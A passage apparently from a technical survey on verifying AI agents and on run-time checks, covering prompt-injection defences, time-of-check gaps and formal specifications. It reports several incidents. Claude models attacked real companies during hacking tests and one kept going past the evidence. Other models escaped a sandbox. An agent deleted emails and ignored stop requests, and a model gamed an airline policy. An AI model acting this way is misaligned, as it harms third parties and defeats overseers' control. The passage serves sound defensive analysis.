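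Developers can also test the configuration they deploy, with its system prompt, tools and permissions, and score the tool calls instead of the replies. This addresses most of the problems reported in *Mind the GAP* and *Behavior Beyond Text*, since both show what goes wrong when a test covers text but the agent acts through tools. Cartagena and Teixeira found that a monitor that records calls without intervening made no measurable difference to the models' behaviour, so developers can collect these scores from live runs. But changing the system prompt can make the results obsolete. In their experiment, the choice of prompt changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points for Claude and 57 for GPT-5.2. Testing with an adaptive attacker gives a better idea of the risk than using fixed attacks, though a stronger attacker may still succeed where that one failed.

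The most effective reply is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions, as CaMeL does. This answers the argument about the next token, because the planning model predicts its program from text that doesn't include the email. But the developer's guarantee then comes from the program and the interpreter, so a sceptic can accept it and still hold that no check on a prompt binds a language model.

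David C recommends this approach and cites CaMeL's paper. He thinks it matters most that ordinary software limits what the system can do. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, Cline's agent could not have run commands after reading a stranger's issue title, because a stranger can't run commands on Cline's systems. After reading a customer's email, the airline's agent could do only what that customer has a right to do, and the cancellation tool would have to enforce that limit.

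## Whether the world at run time is the one the check assumed

Ordinary software has to follow its code, so a proof about the code also applies to what the software does. The proof can still be worthless if the code runs in conditions its programmers didn't anticipate. This happened on the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996.

### A justification that held for Ariane 4

About 37 seconds into the launch sequence, the Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit's software was practically the same as on Ariane 4. One line converted the horizontal bias, a 64-bit number that depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767.

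The engineers knew that such conversions could fail and had found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, whose flight path kept the value below the limit for as long as the software ran, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

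The calculation aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the ground crew could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and didn't need this feature, but kept it. Its back-up unit ran the same software and failed a fraction of a second before the main one. A back-up unit protects against random hardware faults, but this fault was in the software that both units ran.

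Nobody tested the inertial reference unit on Ariane 5's flight path because the project partners had agreed to leave that path out of the unit's specification. In the full flight simulations, engineers replaced the real units with software models, partly because they considered the units already qualified. According to the Inquiry Board, a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault.

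A run-time check did catch the false assumption when the processor detected that the number was too large and raised an error. But the specification required a unit to shut down after any error, and the main computer then interpreted the unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The Board thought the unit should have kept sending its best estimates.

### Whether a contract would have saved the rocket

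Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called the accident a reuse error. They don't blame the engineers for leaving out the protection, since anyone who has proved that a condition can't occur is entitled not to test for it. What they object to is that the 16-bit limit appeared in an obscure part of a document and nowhere in the code. In Eiffel, a language that Meyer designed, it would have been a precondition:

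```
convert (horizontal_bias: INTEGER): INTEGER is
  require
    horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias
```

They think this would probably have prevented the crash, because testers could have switched the check on and reviewers would have compared every call with the precondition.

Other engineers disagreed. Robert Dewar, an advocate of Ada, the language of the failed software, accepted the case for clear interfaces but said that almost any extra care in this area would have avoided the crash. *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (Garlington, 1997) disputes both that contracts were necessary and that they would have been enough. It also argues that checks which run in tests but not in flight change the program's timing, so the tests cover a slightly different program. Jézéquel, in a reply posted alongside Dewar's, conceded that contracts alone are neither sufficient nor necessary, but wrote that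 it is necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it somewhere new. Peter Ladkin, who reviewed the dispute at the University of Bielefeld (1998), found Jézéquel and Meyer's argument mistaken and Garlington's criticism broadly right, but ended up closer to Jézéquel and Meyer's conclusion for a different reason.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. A test with the precondition switched on would have failed only if it used Ariane 5's flight path, and that test would have exposed the fault even without the precondition. In flight, violating the precondition would have raised an error, but the processor raised one anyway. So the contract would have helped mainly by giving someone a written limit to compare with the new rocket's velocity. The Inquiry Board agreed that a declared limit would have revealed the mismatch, but a reviewer would also have needed the flight path,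 which the specification didn't contain.

In the cancellation plan, the missing limit would correspond to an unstated assumption such as "the flight records are never more than a minute old". A small airline might develop the plan using records that update instantly, then sell it to a larger airline that updates its records overnight. The plan and its proof would be unchanged, but the larger airline would have no way of seeing the assumption.

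### A flight that departs between the lookup and the cancellation

Ariane 5's flight path was wrong for the software from the day somebody decided to reuse it. An agent's assumption can also be true when the agent tests it and false a few minutes later:

```
11:58  none_flown("RES123")           ->  true
12:00  the customer's flight departs
12:01  cancel_reservation("RES123")   ->  status: cancelled
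```

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The plan established that the customer had flown no flights by 11:58, but the airline's rule requires that the customer has flown none by 12:01. Ordinary programs have the same problem, but the time between check and use is usually much shorter. An agent has to wait for a language model to read one result and write the next call, and sometimes for a person to approve that call.

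Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, which is a different paper from Cartagena and Teixeira's *Mind the GAP*, looked for such gaps in AgentDojo. Of its 97 ordinary tasks, 66 need at least two tool calls. In 56 of these an early call reads something, such as a calendar, that a later call assumes hasn't changed. They then tried three remedies with GPT-4o as the agent's model:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
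- Stopping the agent when it is about to complete a risky pair of calls. GPT-4o had labelled the risky pairs from the tools' descriptions alone. This detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions, and 14% of those in the agent's plans.
- Fusing a risky pair into one tool, so that the model doesn't have to think between the two calls. In the messaging tasks this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

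With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight of the 66 tasks to five, which is a small improvement on a small sample. It is unclear why only 12% of runs counted as vulnerable when 55 of the 66 plans did. Perhaps the 12% comes from the automatic detector, which misses most cases.

The shorter gap between check and action is the more useful result. If something changes a record at random about once a minute, the chance that it does so during a gap of 1.77 seconds, the average before the combined remedies, is about 3%. The chance falls to about 0.1% for the 0.08 seconds that remained afterwards. But an attacker who can choose the moment, or make many changes in quick succession, can still change the record during the shorter gap.

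### Testing the facts as part of the write

Database engineers make the test part of the write, so that nothing can happen between the two. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares several such tests for agents, using a simulator called ShiftGuard and a real PostgreSQL database.

The usual test is a version check. Every record has a version number that goes up with each change, and the write succeeds only if the number is still the one the agent saw. Suppose the agent reads RES123 at version 17. If the customer then boards a flight, the record moves to version 18 and the cancellation fails, as it should. But the version number doesn't show what changed, so the cancellation also fails if the customer only picks a different meal.

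The alternative is to test the facts that govern the action. For the airline, this could be a single database command:

```
UPDATE reservations SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE id = 'RES123'
  AND status = 'active'
  AND flown = false
  AND booked_at >= now() - interval '24 hours'
```

If any condition is false when the database applies the command, it changes nothing. Adapted to the airline, Zheng and colleagues' comparison looks like this. The "global counter" is a single number that goes up when any reservation changes or a log entry appears:

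| What changes before the cancellation | Global counter | Version check | Governing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer boards a flight | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| The customer picks another meal | blocks | blocks | allows |
| An unrelated log entry appears | blocks | allows | allows |

Their experiments used 16 operations from computer infrastructure, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting somebody a role. In the main database experiment, the agent's part was a script that always proposed the right action. A second program made a change at the worst possible moment, which in some cases made the action unsafe and in others was harmless. There were 3,520 trials for each kind of guard:

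| Guard | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that led to a block | Correct, safe outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Global counter | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version check | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Governing facts | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Lock the record, check, write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |

The last column includes cases in which the second program had already done the job. Locking scored highest because the second program had to wait until the agent finished, so an action that was safe when it was checked was still safe when it was written. At an airline, the boarding gate's update would wait less than a millisecond, and the reservation would already be cancelled when the update ran.

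A runtime monitor that looks up the flight records, approves a call and then lets the tool run is performing the separate check in the second row, which did no better in this experiment than having no guard at all. The experiment was deliberately harsh, though. When Zheng and colleagues instead let up to 16 other programs change records at random times, a separate check just before the write allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, compared with up to 66.0% without a guard. So a monitor that rereads the records immediately before the action prevents nearly all accidental unsafe writes, but preventing the rest requires a test inside the write.

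How much the version check reduces safe completions depends on how often harmless changes happen, and Zheng and colleagues set the proportion of harmless changes themselves. When 16 programs made changes at random and 70% of the changes were harmless, agents safely completed 77.8% of attempts with the governing facts, 33.5% with the version check and 3.5% with the global counter. An airline whose customers rarely change their bookings would lose much less by using version numbers. The governing-facts check and the version check differ little in speed, at 0.19 and 0.10 milliseconds.

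A version check can also fail if the model supplies the version number. Zheng and colleagues collected 3,456 proposed actions from three small open-weight models, each with the version number the model expected. When the guard used the model's number, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, compared with none when it used the number that the software had recorded at the lookup. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini gave a different version number from the one it had seen. Sometimes that number happened to match the record's new version, so the guard allowed the write. The false date from the customer's email is the same kind of mistake, and taking the value from the system that stores it fixes both.

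The models' confidence did not distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. This isn't surprising, because a model can't detect a change that happens after its lookup.

An agent's response to a block depends on the information it gets. Zheng and colleagues replayed 1,839 blocks in which retrying was always unsafe. The models retried 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were given another out-of-date reading. They retried 5.2% of the time when they were given the current state and told that a precondition had failed, and 1.6% when the specific condition was named. A message such as "the customer has now flown a flight" is therefore better than "version conflict", but the guard has to stay in place either way.

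### Conditions that nobody wrote down

Testing the governing facts works only if somebody has listed them. Zheng and colleagues tried five dangers that their conditions didn't mention, such as an approval that expires after the agent reads it, or a file that another job starts using just before the agent deletes it. The guard allowed the unsafe action in every trial. The version check stopped three of the five dangers, because those changes happened to touch the same record.

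Because the version check blocks a cancellation after any change, even a new meal choice, it also blocks one after a change whose importance nobody foresaw. An airline that isn't sure it has listed every relevant fact might accept some needless refusals to get this protection, at least for actions it can't undo.

The version check and the global counter also failed to detect the other two dangers, because the changes were in separate tables and affected neither number. Adding the missing condition isn't always enough either. Zheng and colleagues extended the delete command so that it also looked for other jobs using the file. This stopped the deletion if another job had already registered its use, but if the job was registering at the same moment, the command worked from a slightly older view of the database and deleted the file in all 100 trials. The deletion became safe only when both the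 agent's tool and the other job were changed to lock the file's record first, which added about 0.2 milliseconds.

These results cover one database and 16 artificial operations, and the same researchers developed both the guards and the program that judged the outcomes. The zeros in the tables mostly confirm that the conditions covered the dangers they were written for. The needless blocks are more informative, as is how completely the protection disappeared outside the listed conditions.

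### Approvals and tool definitions that go out of date

Permissions and tools can change after a check too. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found the same mistake in several separate lines of work, which is that authorisation is "checked once and trusted forever". For example, a permission that a user grants for one subtask stays valid after the subtask ends, or an agent keeps trusting a tool that a developer approved once, even if the tool later changes.

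Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, propose a rule against this, which they call fresh finality. Before an agent's action can take effect, it needs a permit for that exact action. The software that carries out the action then rechecks the permit immediately beforehand. It tests, among other things, whether:

- the caller and the action are the ones named in the permit
- the policy is still the one under which the system issued the permit
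- the permit is unexpired and unused, and nobody has revoked the approval behind it

If a supervisor approves a cancellation at nine and withdraws the approval at ten, an agent cannot carry out the cancellation at eleven, even though its permit was valid when the agent received it.

The permit also contains a digest of the tool's definition, a short fingerprint computed from the text. If the supplier of `none_flown` changes its description from "no flight on this reservation" to "no flight on the outbound trip", the digest changes and permits for the old tool stop working. But if the supplier changes only the tool's code, the digest stays the same, and the plan would rely on a contract that the tool no longer meets.

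In Zheng and Yang's tests, none of 2,560 simulated attacks caused a harmful effect with all the controls in place, while 65.6% succeeded against the best incomplete combination. The tests involved no language model, and the attacks were instances of 32 kinds of fault that the researchers had chosen. The result therefore shows, as Zheng and Yang acknowledge, that the software does what its design requires. They list the design's assumptions, including that trusted sources are accurate and that every route to a protected effect passes through the recheck.

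### Cybersecurity tests that reached the real internet

In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's network. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts said that the environment was a simulation without internet access. The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that had built the tests.

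One fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

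In July Anthropic described these cases as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had false information. Its alignment assessment in September was harsher. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the environment was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same tool outputs one at a time were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue. The false assumption made the incident possible, but a more careful model would have noticed that the assumption was wrong and stopped.

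A check on the prompt would have found nothing wrong, because the sentence about internet access was clear even though it was false. Testing the assumption would have caught the problem before the evaluation started. The test only required a program on the test machine to try to open an outside address. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

Checks on individual actions would mostly have worked too. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it runs, reliably catch this behaviour. The filters on its released products would have blocked two or all three of the main incidents, depending on the filter. But one set of monitors, which reads the model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's written statement that its surroundings were simulated. A monitor that relies on the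 agent's description of the world shares the agent's mistakes, so the monitor for the cancellation tool should check the airline's records, not the agent's summary of them.

The sceptics' objection to prompts also applies here, since a sentence about the environment doesn't restrict anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which would be false if a misconfiguration gave the model access. The instruction would still apply, but the model could disobey it, so the same guidance also requires isolation and live monitoring.

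### An instruction that disappeared from the input

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she approved. By her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), this had worked well on a small trial inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary to make room. The summary left out her instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails. It kept going while she messaged it from her phone to stop, and she had to run to her computer to end it.

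The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that the agent tried to delete emails, and it gives the same cause. Both entries rely on Yue's description. Compaction doesn't explain why the agent ignored the later messages, which were presumably still in its input.

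The instruction and the tools were the same in both inboxes, but the rest of the model's input differed. A trial on a small inbox couldn't reveal a fault that appears only when the input is too long. The airline's agent could lose its cancellation policy in the same way during a long conversation with a customer.

A monitor on the deletion tool that required Yue to confirm each batch would have prevented the damage. Compaction wouldn't have affected this rule, because it wouldn't have been part of the conversation. A verified plan with a confirmation step before the deletion would also have worked if an interpreter had run it, but not if the plan had only been in the agent's input, where compaction could have removed it too. A program could also have tested the assumption that the instruction was still present by searching the model's input for it before each call. That would have detected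 the loss, though the model might still have disobeyed an instruction that was in its input.

### Permissions that were broader than expected

In December 2025, a service of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, went down after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times report whose sources said the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

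Amazon disputes this account and blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It says that the disruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action unless users configure it otherwise, and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon has an interest in protecting its product's reputation. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents about a later series of incidents at first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but that this reference disappeared before a meeting about the incidents.

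The two accounts are compatible, however. The agent may have chosen a drastic repair, and the role's permissions allowed it. Whichever is to blame, the engineers had apparently assumed, wrongly, that the role couldn't do so much damage.

A check on the agent's instructions or plan wouldn't have revealed the role's permissions, which belong to the instantiation context. But permissions are stored as data, so a program can compare what a role allows with what the task needs, and refuse to start the agent if the role allows more. A monitor with a rule against deleting live environments would have stopped the action. Kiro also checks each action by requesting authorisation by default, but this relies on a person reading the request and understanding its consequences. Amazon has since required a colleague to review access to live systems.

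### Which assumptions a program can test

In all these cases, somebody could have written a program to test the assumption that failed. Some other assumptions are beyond the reach of any program that runs alongside the agent:

| Assumption | Can a program test it at run time? |
|---|---|
| The database lists no flown flight | Yes, in the command that cancels |
| The agent's role has only the expected permissions | Yes, by reading the role |
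| The tool's definition is the approved one | Yes, by comparing digests |
| The approval is still valid | Yes, if the tool can consult whoever issues approvals |
| The agent has no internet access | In one direction only |
| The tool does what its definition says | Only where another source can confirm the result |
| The flight records match what has happened | Not from the records alone |
| No other route leads to the same effect | No |

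One successful connection disproves the assumption that an agent has no internet access, but failed attempts can't prove it, because there may be a route that nobody tried. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's models found such a route in July 2026, when they escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

An approval can also become out of date before the action it permits. In one of Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the guard asked a separate authorisation service for permission and then wrote to the database. If the service withdrew the permission between the two steps, the write still went ahead, which made 9.1% of all trials unsafe. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the service should issue a token that the database validates as part of the write.

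Detecting a false assumption helps only if a safe response is still available. Ariane 5's processor detected one, but the rocket was in the air and both units had to shut down. An agent about to cancel a booking can usually just stop, but one halfway through swapping one trip for another may have no harmless option left. An agent should therefore test its assumptions before the first call it can't undo, and again before each later one.

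Engineers can sometimes make an untestable assumption testable by changing the system around the agent. For example, if an airline updates its flight records overnight, no test at noon will show that a customer flew at eight that morning. But if the boarding gate writes to the reservation record whenever it scans a pass, the cancellation command can check whether the customer has flown. This still relies on the gate staff to let nobody board without a scan.

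## Which properties carry over, and whether the specification says what was meant

A check on the plan can still be misleading even if the flight records are accurate, the agent's permissions are as expected, and an interpreter executes the verified plan line by line. Some properties of a template no longer hold once its gaps are filled, even though each individual run looks fine. Other properties carry over but are the wrong ones, because the specification doesn't match what its authors wanted.

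### Narrowing what a template allows

A template usually allows several courses of action. For example, a cancellation plan might end with "tell the customer by email or text message", and an airline that always sends emails has narrowed that choice. Computer scientists call this refinement. If $\mathrm{Tr}(T)$ is the set of all traces that a template $T$ allows, then an instance $I$ refines $T$ when

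$$\mathrm{Tr}(I) \subseteq \mathrm{Tr}(T)$$

A rule such as "no cancellation without an earlier check for flown flights" defines a set $P$ of good traces. A proof about the template shows that $\mathrm{Tr}(T) \subseteq P$, and it follows that $\mathrm{Tr}(I) \subseteq P$. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call any requirement that applies to one trace at a time a "trace property" and note that refinement never invalidates one. Trace properties include both safety and liveness properties.

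For a property to carry over, the instance can narrow the template's choices but must not add to them. If a monitor interrupts a plan halfway, as with the unresolved incident ticket in CaMeLoT, the shortened trace may not be one the template allows.

Other requirements concern the whole set of traces. Clarkson and Schneider call these hyperproperties, and one of their examples is the average response time over all runs. Suppose an agent answers half of its requests in 10 seconds and half in 50, for an average of 30. An instance that always takes the slow route averages 50 seconds, although the original agent could also produce each of its runs.

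A prompt's conformance has the same weakness, because it is measured as a share of runs. Suppose a prompt conformed on 99% of last year's messages, and all the violations were among the 2% written by travel agents. A travel agency that adopts the prompt can expect 50% conformance.

### A program that may output either bit

Secrecy is the best-known property that refinement can destroy. Let $h$ be a secret bit, and take a program that may output either 0 or 1. The output tells an observer nothing about $h$, because both outputs are possible whatever $h$ is. The other two programs in this table are refinements of the first:

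| Program | Possible outputs if $h = 0$ | Possible outputs if $h = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output either bit | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Always output 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output $h$ | 0 | 1 |

The program that outputs $h$ reveals the secret completely, yet it never outputs anything the original program couldn't. Like any breach of noninterference, the leak can be detected only by comparing runs.

Clarkson and Schneider use almost the same example. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, had made the point with a system that has secret and public users. A system that may show the public users any output at all trivially keeps the secrets, but one of its refinements repeats each secret input to the public users a step later.

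Replacing a tool can have the same effect. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) describes a program that keeps a secret when it uses an idealised version of a shared data structure, but can leak the secret with a real implementation that correctly refines the ideal one. The program's safety properties still hold after the swap. In *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025), two ways of sending a message both refine the same secure specification, but one of them lets the sender learn about the receiver's state. So if an airline replaces `get_reservation` with a faster version that meets the same contract, its proofs about flown flights still hold, but a proof about secrecy might not.

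The leak can also be deliberate. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) shows how a malicious developer can hide extra data in an implementation that meets its formal specification, then use that data to change later results.

### An email with open wording

A plan for an agent can lose secrecy in the same way. Suppose the airline also tells a partner hotel about each cancellation, so the plan has two more lines:

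```
7  text = write_message("Tell the hotel that r is cancelled")
8  send_email(hotel, text)
```

The plan sets no limits on `text`, which a language model writes during the run. The plan's full set of traces reveals no secrets, because any text could go to the hotel whatever the customer's circumstances. But the model's input includes the customer's reason for cancelling, since travel insurance covers only some reasons. The model writes that the guest has cancelled because of her surgery, so the hotel learns something private. The plan allows this trace, and the cancellation itself follows the rules.

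Soteria's plan language has a construct called `llm_eval` for such gaps, which uses a language model to work out a value. The plan can attach a condition to that value. The verifier assumes the condition holds, and the software tests it during the run. In an example from He and colleagues, the model selects flights and the condition is that each has enough seats. But no condition on a single email can express the requirement that the hotel would have received the same text about a healthy guest. He and colleagues' sample rules for email require a non-empty subject and an "@" in the recipient's address, and the email about the surgery meets both.

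The more a template leaves open, the more easily it passes a secrecy test that checks only what is possible. Passing such a test therefore gives very little assurance that a plan completed by a language model will keep information secret at run time.

One solution is to use a stricter definition of secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves any requirement that holds for every subset of a set of traces whenever it holds for the whole set. One such requirement is that any two runs that look the same to an outsider at the start must also look the same afterwards. If no pair of runs in a set breaks this rule, no pair in a subset breaks it either. The program that may output either bit fails this test, as does the hotel plan, so the developer learns of the problem at build time. However, the plan then has to fix the wording of the email.

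*The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2007) changes the definition of refinement instead. Under its definition, a refinement must not shrink the set $H$ of values that the secret could still have, as far as an outsider can tell. $H$ is $\{0, 1\}$ after "output either bit" but contains only the true value after "output $h$", so the second program no longer counts as a refinement of the first.

A simpler approach for the hotel email would be to have a separate model write the text without receiving the customer's reason. The wording could then vary from run to run, but it couldn't depend on the reason. This property is again noninterference, and it holds whatever wording the model chooses.

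### Deleting two files by deleting all of them

The cancellation plan turned away business-class passengers because its specification left out part of the airline's policy. A specification can also be so weak that harmful actions satisfy it. In an example from Meijer, a user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. The deletion tool accepts patterns, and the model writes a workflow with one call, `delete_file("*.txt")`, because that is shorter than two calls.

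Let $F$ be the set of files before the call and $F'$ the set afterwards. The obvious contract for the tool is that every file matching the pattern $p$ is gone:

$$\forall f \in \mathrm{match}(p):\quad f \notin F'$$

The obvious specification for the task is

$$\texttt{foo.txt} \notin F' \ \wedge\ \texttt{bar.txt} \notin F'$$

Both names match `*.txt`, so the verifier accepts the workflow. If the folder also contains `notes.txt`, the agent deletes that too, and the proof is still correct.

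What is missing is a frame condition, which states what must stay the same. Meijer adds one to the tool's contract:

$$\forall f \notin \mathrm{match}(p):\quad f \in F' \Leftrightarrow f \in F$$

He writes that the workflow then fails verification, but this clause alone isn't enough. It guarantees that the tool leaves other kinds of file alone, and the task's specification still doesn't mention `notes.txt`. The task needs a frame condition of its own:

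$$\forall f \notin \{\texttt{foo.txt}, \texttt{bar.txt}\}:\quad f \in F' \Leftrightarrow f \in F$$

With both clauses, the verifier accepts two separate deletions but rejects `*.txt`, because some folder might contain another text file. Without the tool's clause, it could not accept the separate deletions either, because deleting `foo.txt` might then affect any file on the computer.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 as the frame problem. Classical planning solves it for tools by convention, because any fact that an action schema doesn't mention stays as it was. It doesn't solve it for tasks, because a goal is a list of facts that must be true at the end, and every state that includes them counts as success. An agent could therefore achieve the goal "RES123 is cancelled" by cancelling all of the customer's trips. Soteria's worked example uses only that condition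 as its formal test of whether the agent has completed the task.

### How accurately language models write specifications

Writing formal specifications takes expertise, so researchers have tried using language models to write them. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models could turn an English description into PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. The models received the action schemas and had to write the starting state and the goal.

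The same problem can be written in many ways, so Zuo and colleagues built a program to compare each answer with a reference. The program turns both into graphs of objects and facts, adds any facts that the goal implies, and tests whether the graphs match. Of GPT-4o's problems, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right task. The highest share describing the right task was 34.2%, from the open-weight model Gemma 2 27B after extra training on the benchmark's examples.

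Dantas and colleagues cite this range to support their view that specification is the bottleneck for safe agents. The figures describe models from 2024, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Those models also misunderstood the tasks less badly than the figures suggest. Many answers were marked wrong because the model had added object types that the action schemas didn't use, and accuracy rose sharply when Zuo and colleagues ignored these types. The gap between 94.4% and 24.8% still matters because a planner will solve the wrong problem without any sign of an error.

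Newer results are much better. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from employees of their company, which uses planning software to test video games. Most of the goals came from people who had never written PDDL. Six models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4, translated 92% to 96% of the goals correctly. The task was easier than in *Planetarium*, because the models wrote only the goal and received a list of the objects, so better models explain only part of the improvement.

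Half of the 90 goals could not be expressed with the available predicates and objects, and the right answer was to say so. The six models gave 270 answers to these goals, and in 18 (about 7%) the model wrote a formal goal anyway. This was the most common kind of mistake, and it is dangerous in an agent. If an airline employee asks for a cancellation "only if the customer has a good reason", the model might write a formal goal without that condition, and a planner would then achieve it.

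Newer models also provide some indirect evidence. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5.4, using planning files generated from English, solved every problem in three of four sets and over 90% in the fourth. A plan that works suggests the specification was good enough for that problem, but not that it was right in every detail. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) still scores GPT-5.5 separately on whether its planning problems work and whether they match the intended task.

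All these tests use planning problems and goals, which describe what an agent should achieve. There is much less evidence on rules about what an agent must not do.

### What 100% conformance means

*Soteria* is one of the few papers that describe what it takes to formalise such rules. It uses 24 formulas for the airline tasks, 33 for the retail tasks and 41 for the office and computer tasks. A language model drafted each set from the written policy and the tool descriptions. The researchers then inspected the drafts, wrote formulas for missing cases, and checked clause by clause whether the formulas covered every relevant rule in the policy. This took a few hours per benchmark.

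While auditing the experimental results, He and colleagues found that the procedure had left some formulas that misstated the policy and some rules with no formula. They corrected both but don't report how many formulas they changed. A developer who followed the procedure without the audit would presumably have deployed the agent with these mistakes.

Soteria's "100% conformance" means no run broke a tool's precondition or any of the formulas. The monitor blocked calls using the same formulas that defined a violation, so neither the monitor nor the score could reveal a mistake in the formulas. The formulas also aim to cover only rules about changes to data whose violations can be detected from a trace of tool calls, so an agent that gives a customer false information about the refund policy can still conform. Conformance also doesn't mean the agent did its job, since the success rates were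 well below 100%.

One airline rule requires a change of flights to keep the trip's origin and destination. But the printed formula is true if the agent has already searched for flights on the original route, or if it changes the cabin class at the same time. So an agent could search for flights on the customer's original route from New York to Chicago, then rebook the customer to Miami without violating the formula. None of the other four formulas about modifying a booking mentions the route. He et al. abbreviate some formulas in print, so their software may be stricter.

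Another case shows how hard it can be to tell what a policy means. In a run without a guardrail, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a booking to business class and then cancelled it, because business-class passengers may cancel at any time. He and colleagues call this an unintended workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But their formula for cancellations is satisfied if any earlier lookup of the booking showed business class. An agent could upgrade the booking, look it up again, confirm that no flight has been flown, and cancel without violating the formula.

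This run got full marks on the benchmark, which compares the final database with a reference, so the reference solution presumably includes the upgrade too. If so, the people who wrote the benchmark and the people who formalised its policy disagree about what the airline wants, and a proof cannot show which of them is right.

### Proofs that held while the system failed

Ordinary software offers older and better-documented examples. Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle item, discarding the half that can't contain the value, and repeating. Jon Bentley published a version with a proof of correctness in *Programming Pearls* in the 1980s. In 2006 Joshua Bloch reported on Google's research blog that Bentley's program had a bug, and that his own version in the standard Java library had contained the same bug for about nine years. The faulty line calculates the middle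 position:

```
mid = (low + high) / 2
```

In the proof, `low` and `high` are mathematical integers, which have no upper limit. A Java `int` can't exceed 2,147,483,647. In a very long list, `low` might be 1.2 billion and `high` 1.3 billion. Their sum wraps around to −1,794,967,296, and half of that is not a position in any list. Writing `low + (high - low) / 2` avoids this overflow.

The specification of the search and the reasoning were correct, but the reasoning relied on an unstated assumption that "+" returns the true sum, which fails for large numbers. As with Ariane 5, the program worked for years because nobody gave it values outside the range where the assumption was true.

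In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that run across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. They read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols the proofs covered.

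The verified parts behaved as proved, so these results favour proofs more than one would think from the number 16. The CaMeL bug that Choi and colleagues reported in 2026, which dropped the labels on extracted values, was likewise in the code meant to implement a sound design. An airline that has verified its cancellation plan should therefore spend its testing time on the interpreter, the tools and the formulas.

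### Whether a wrong specification harms run-time checks equally

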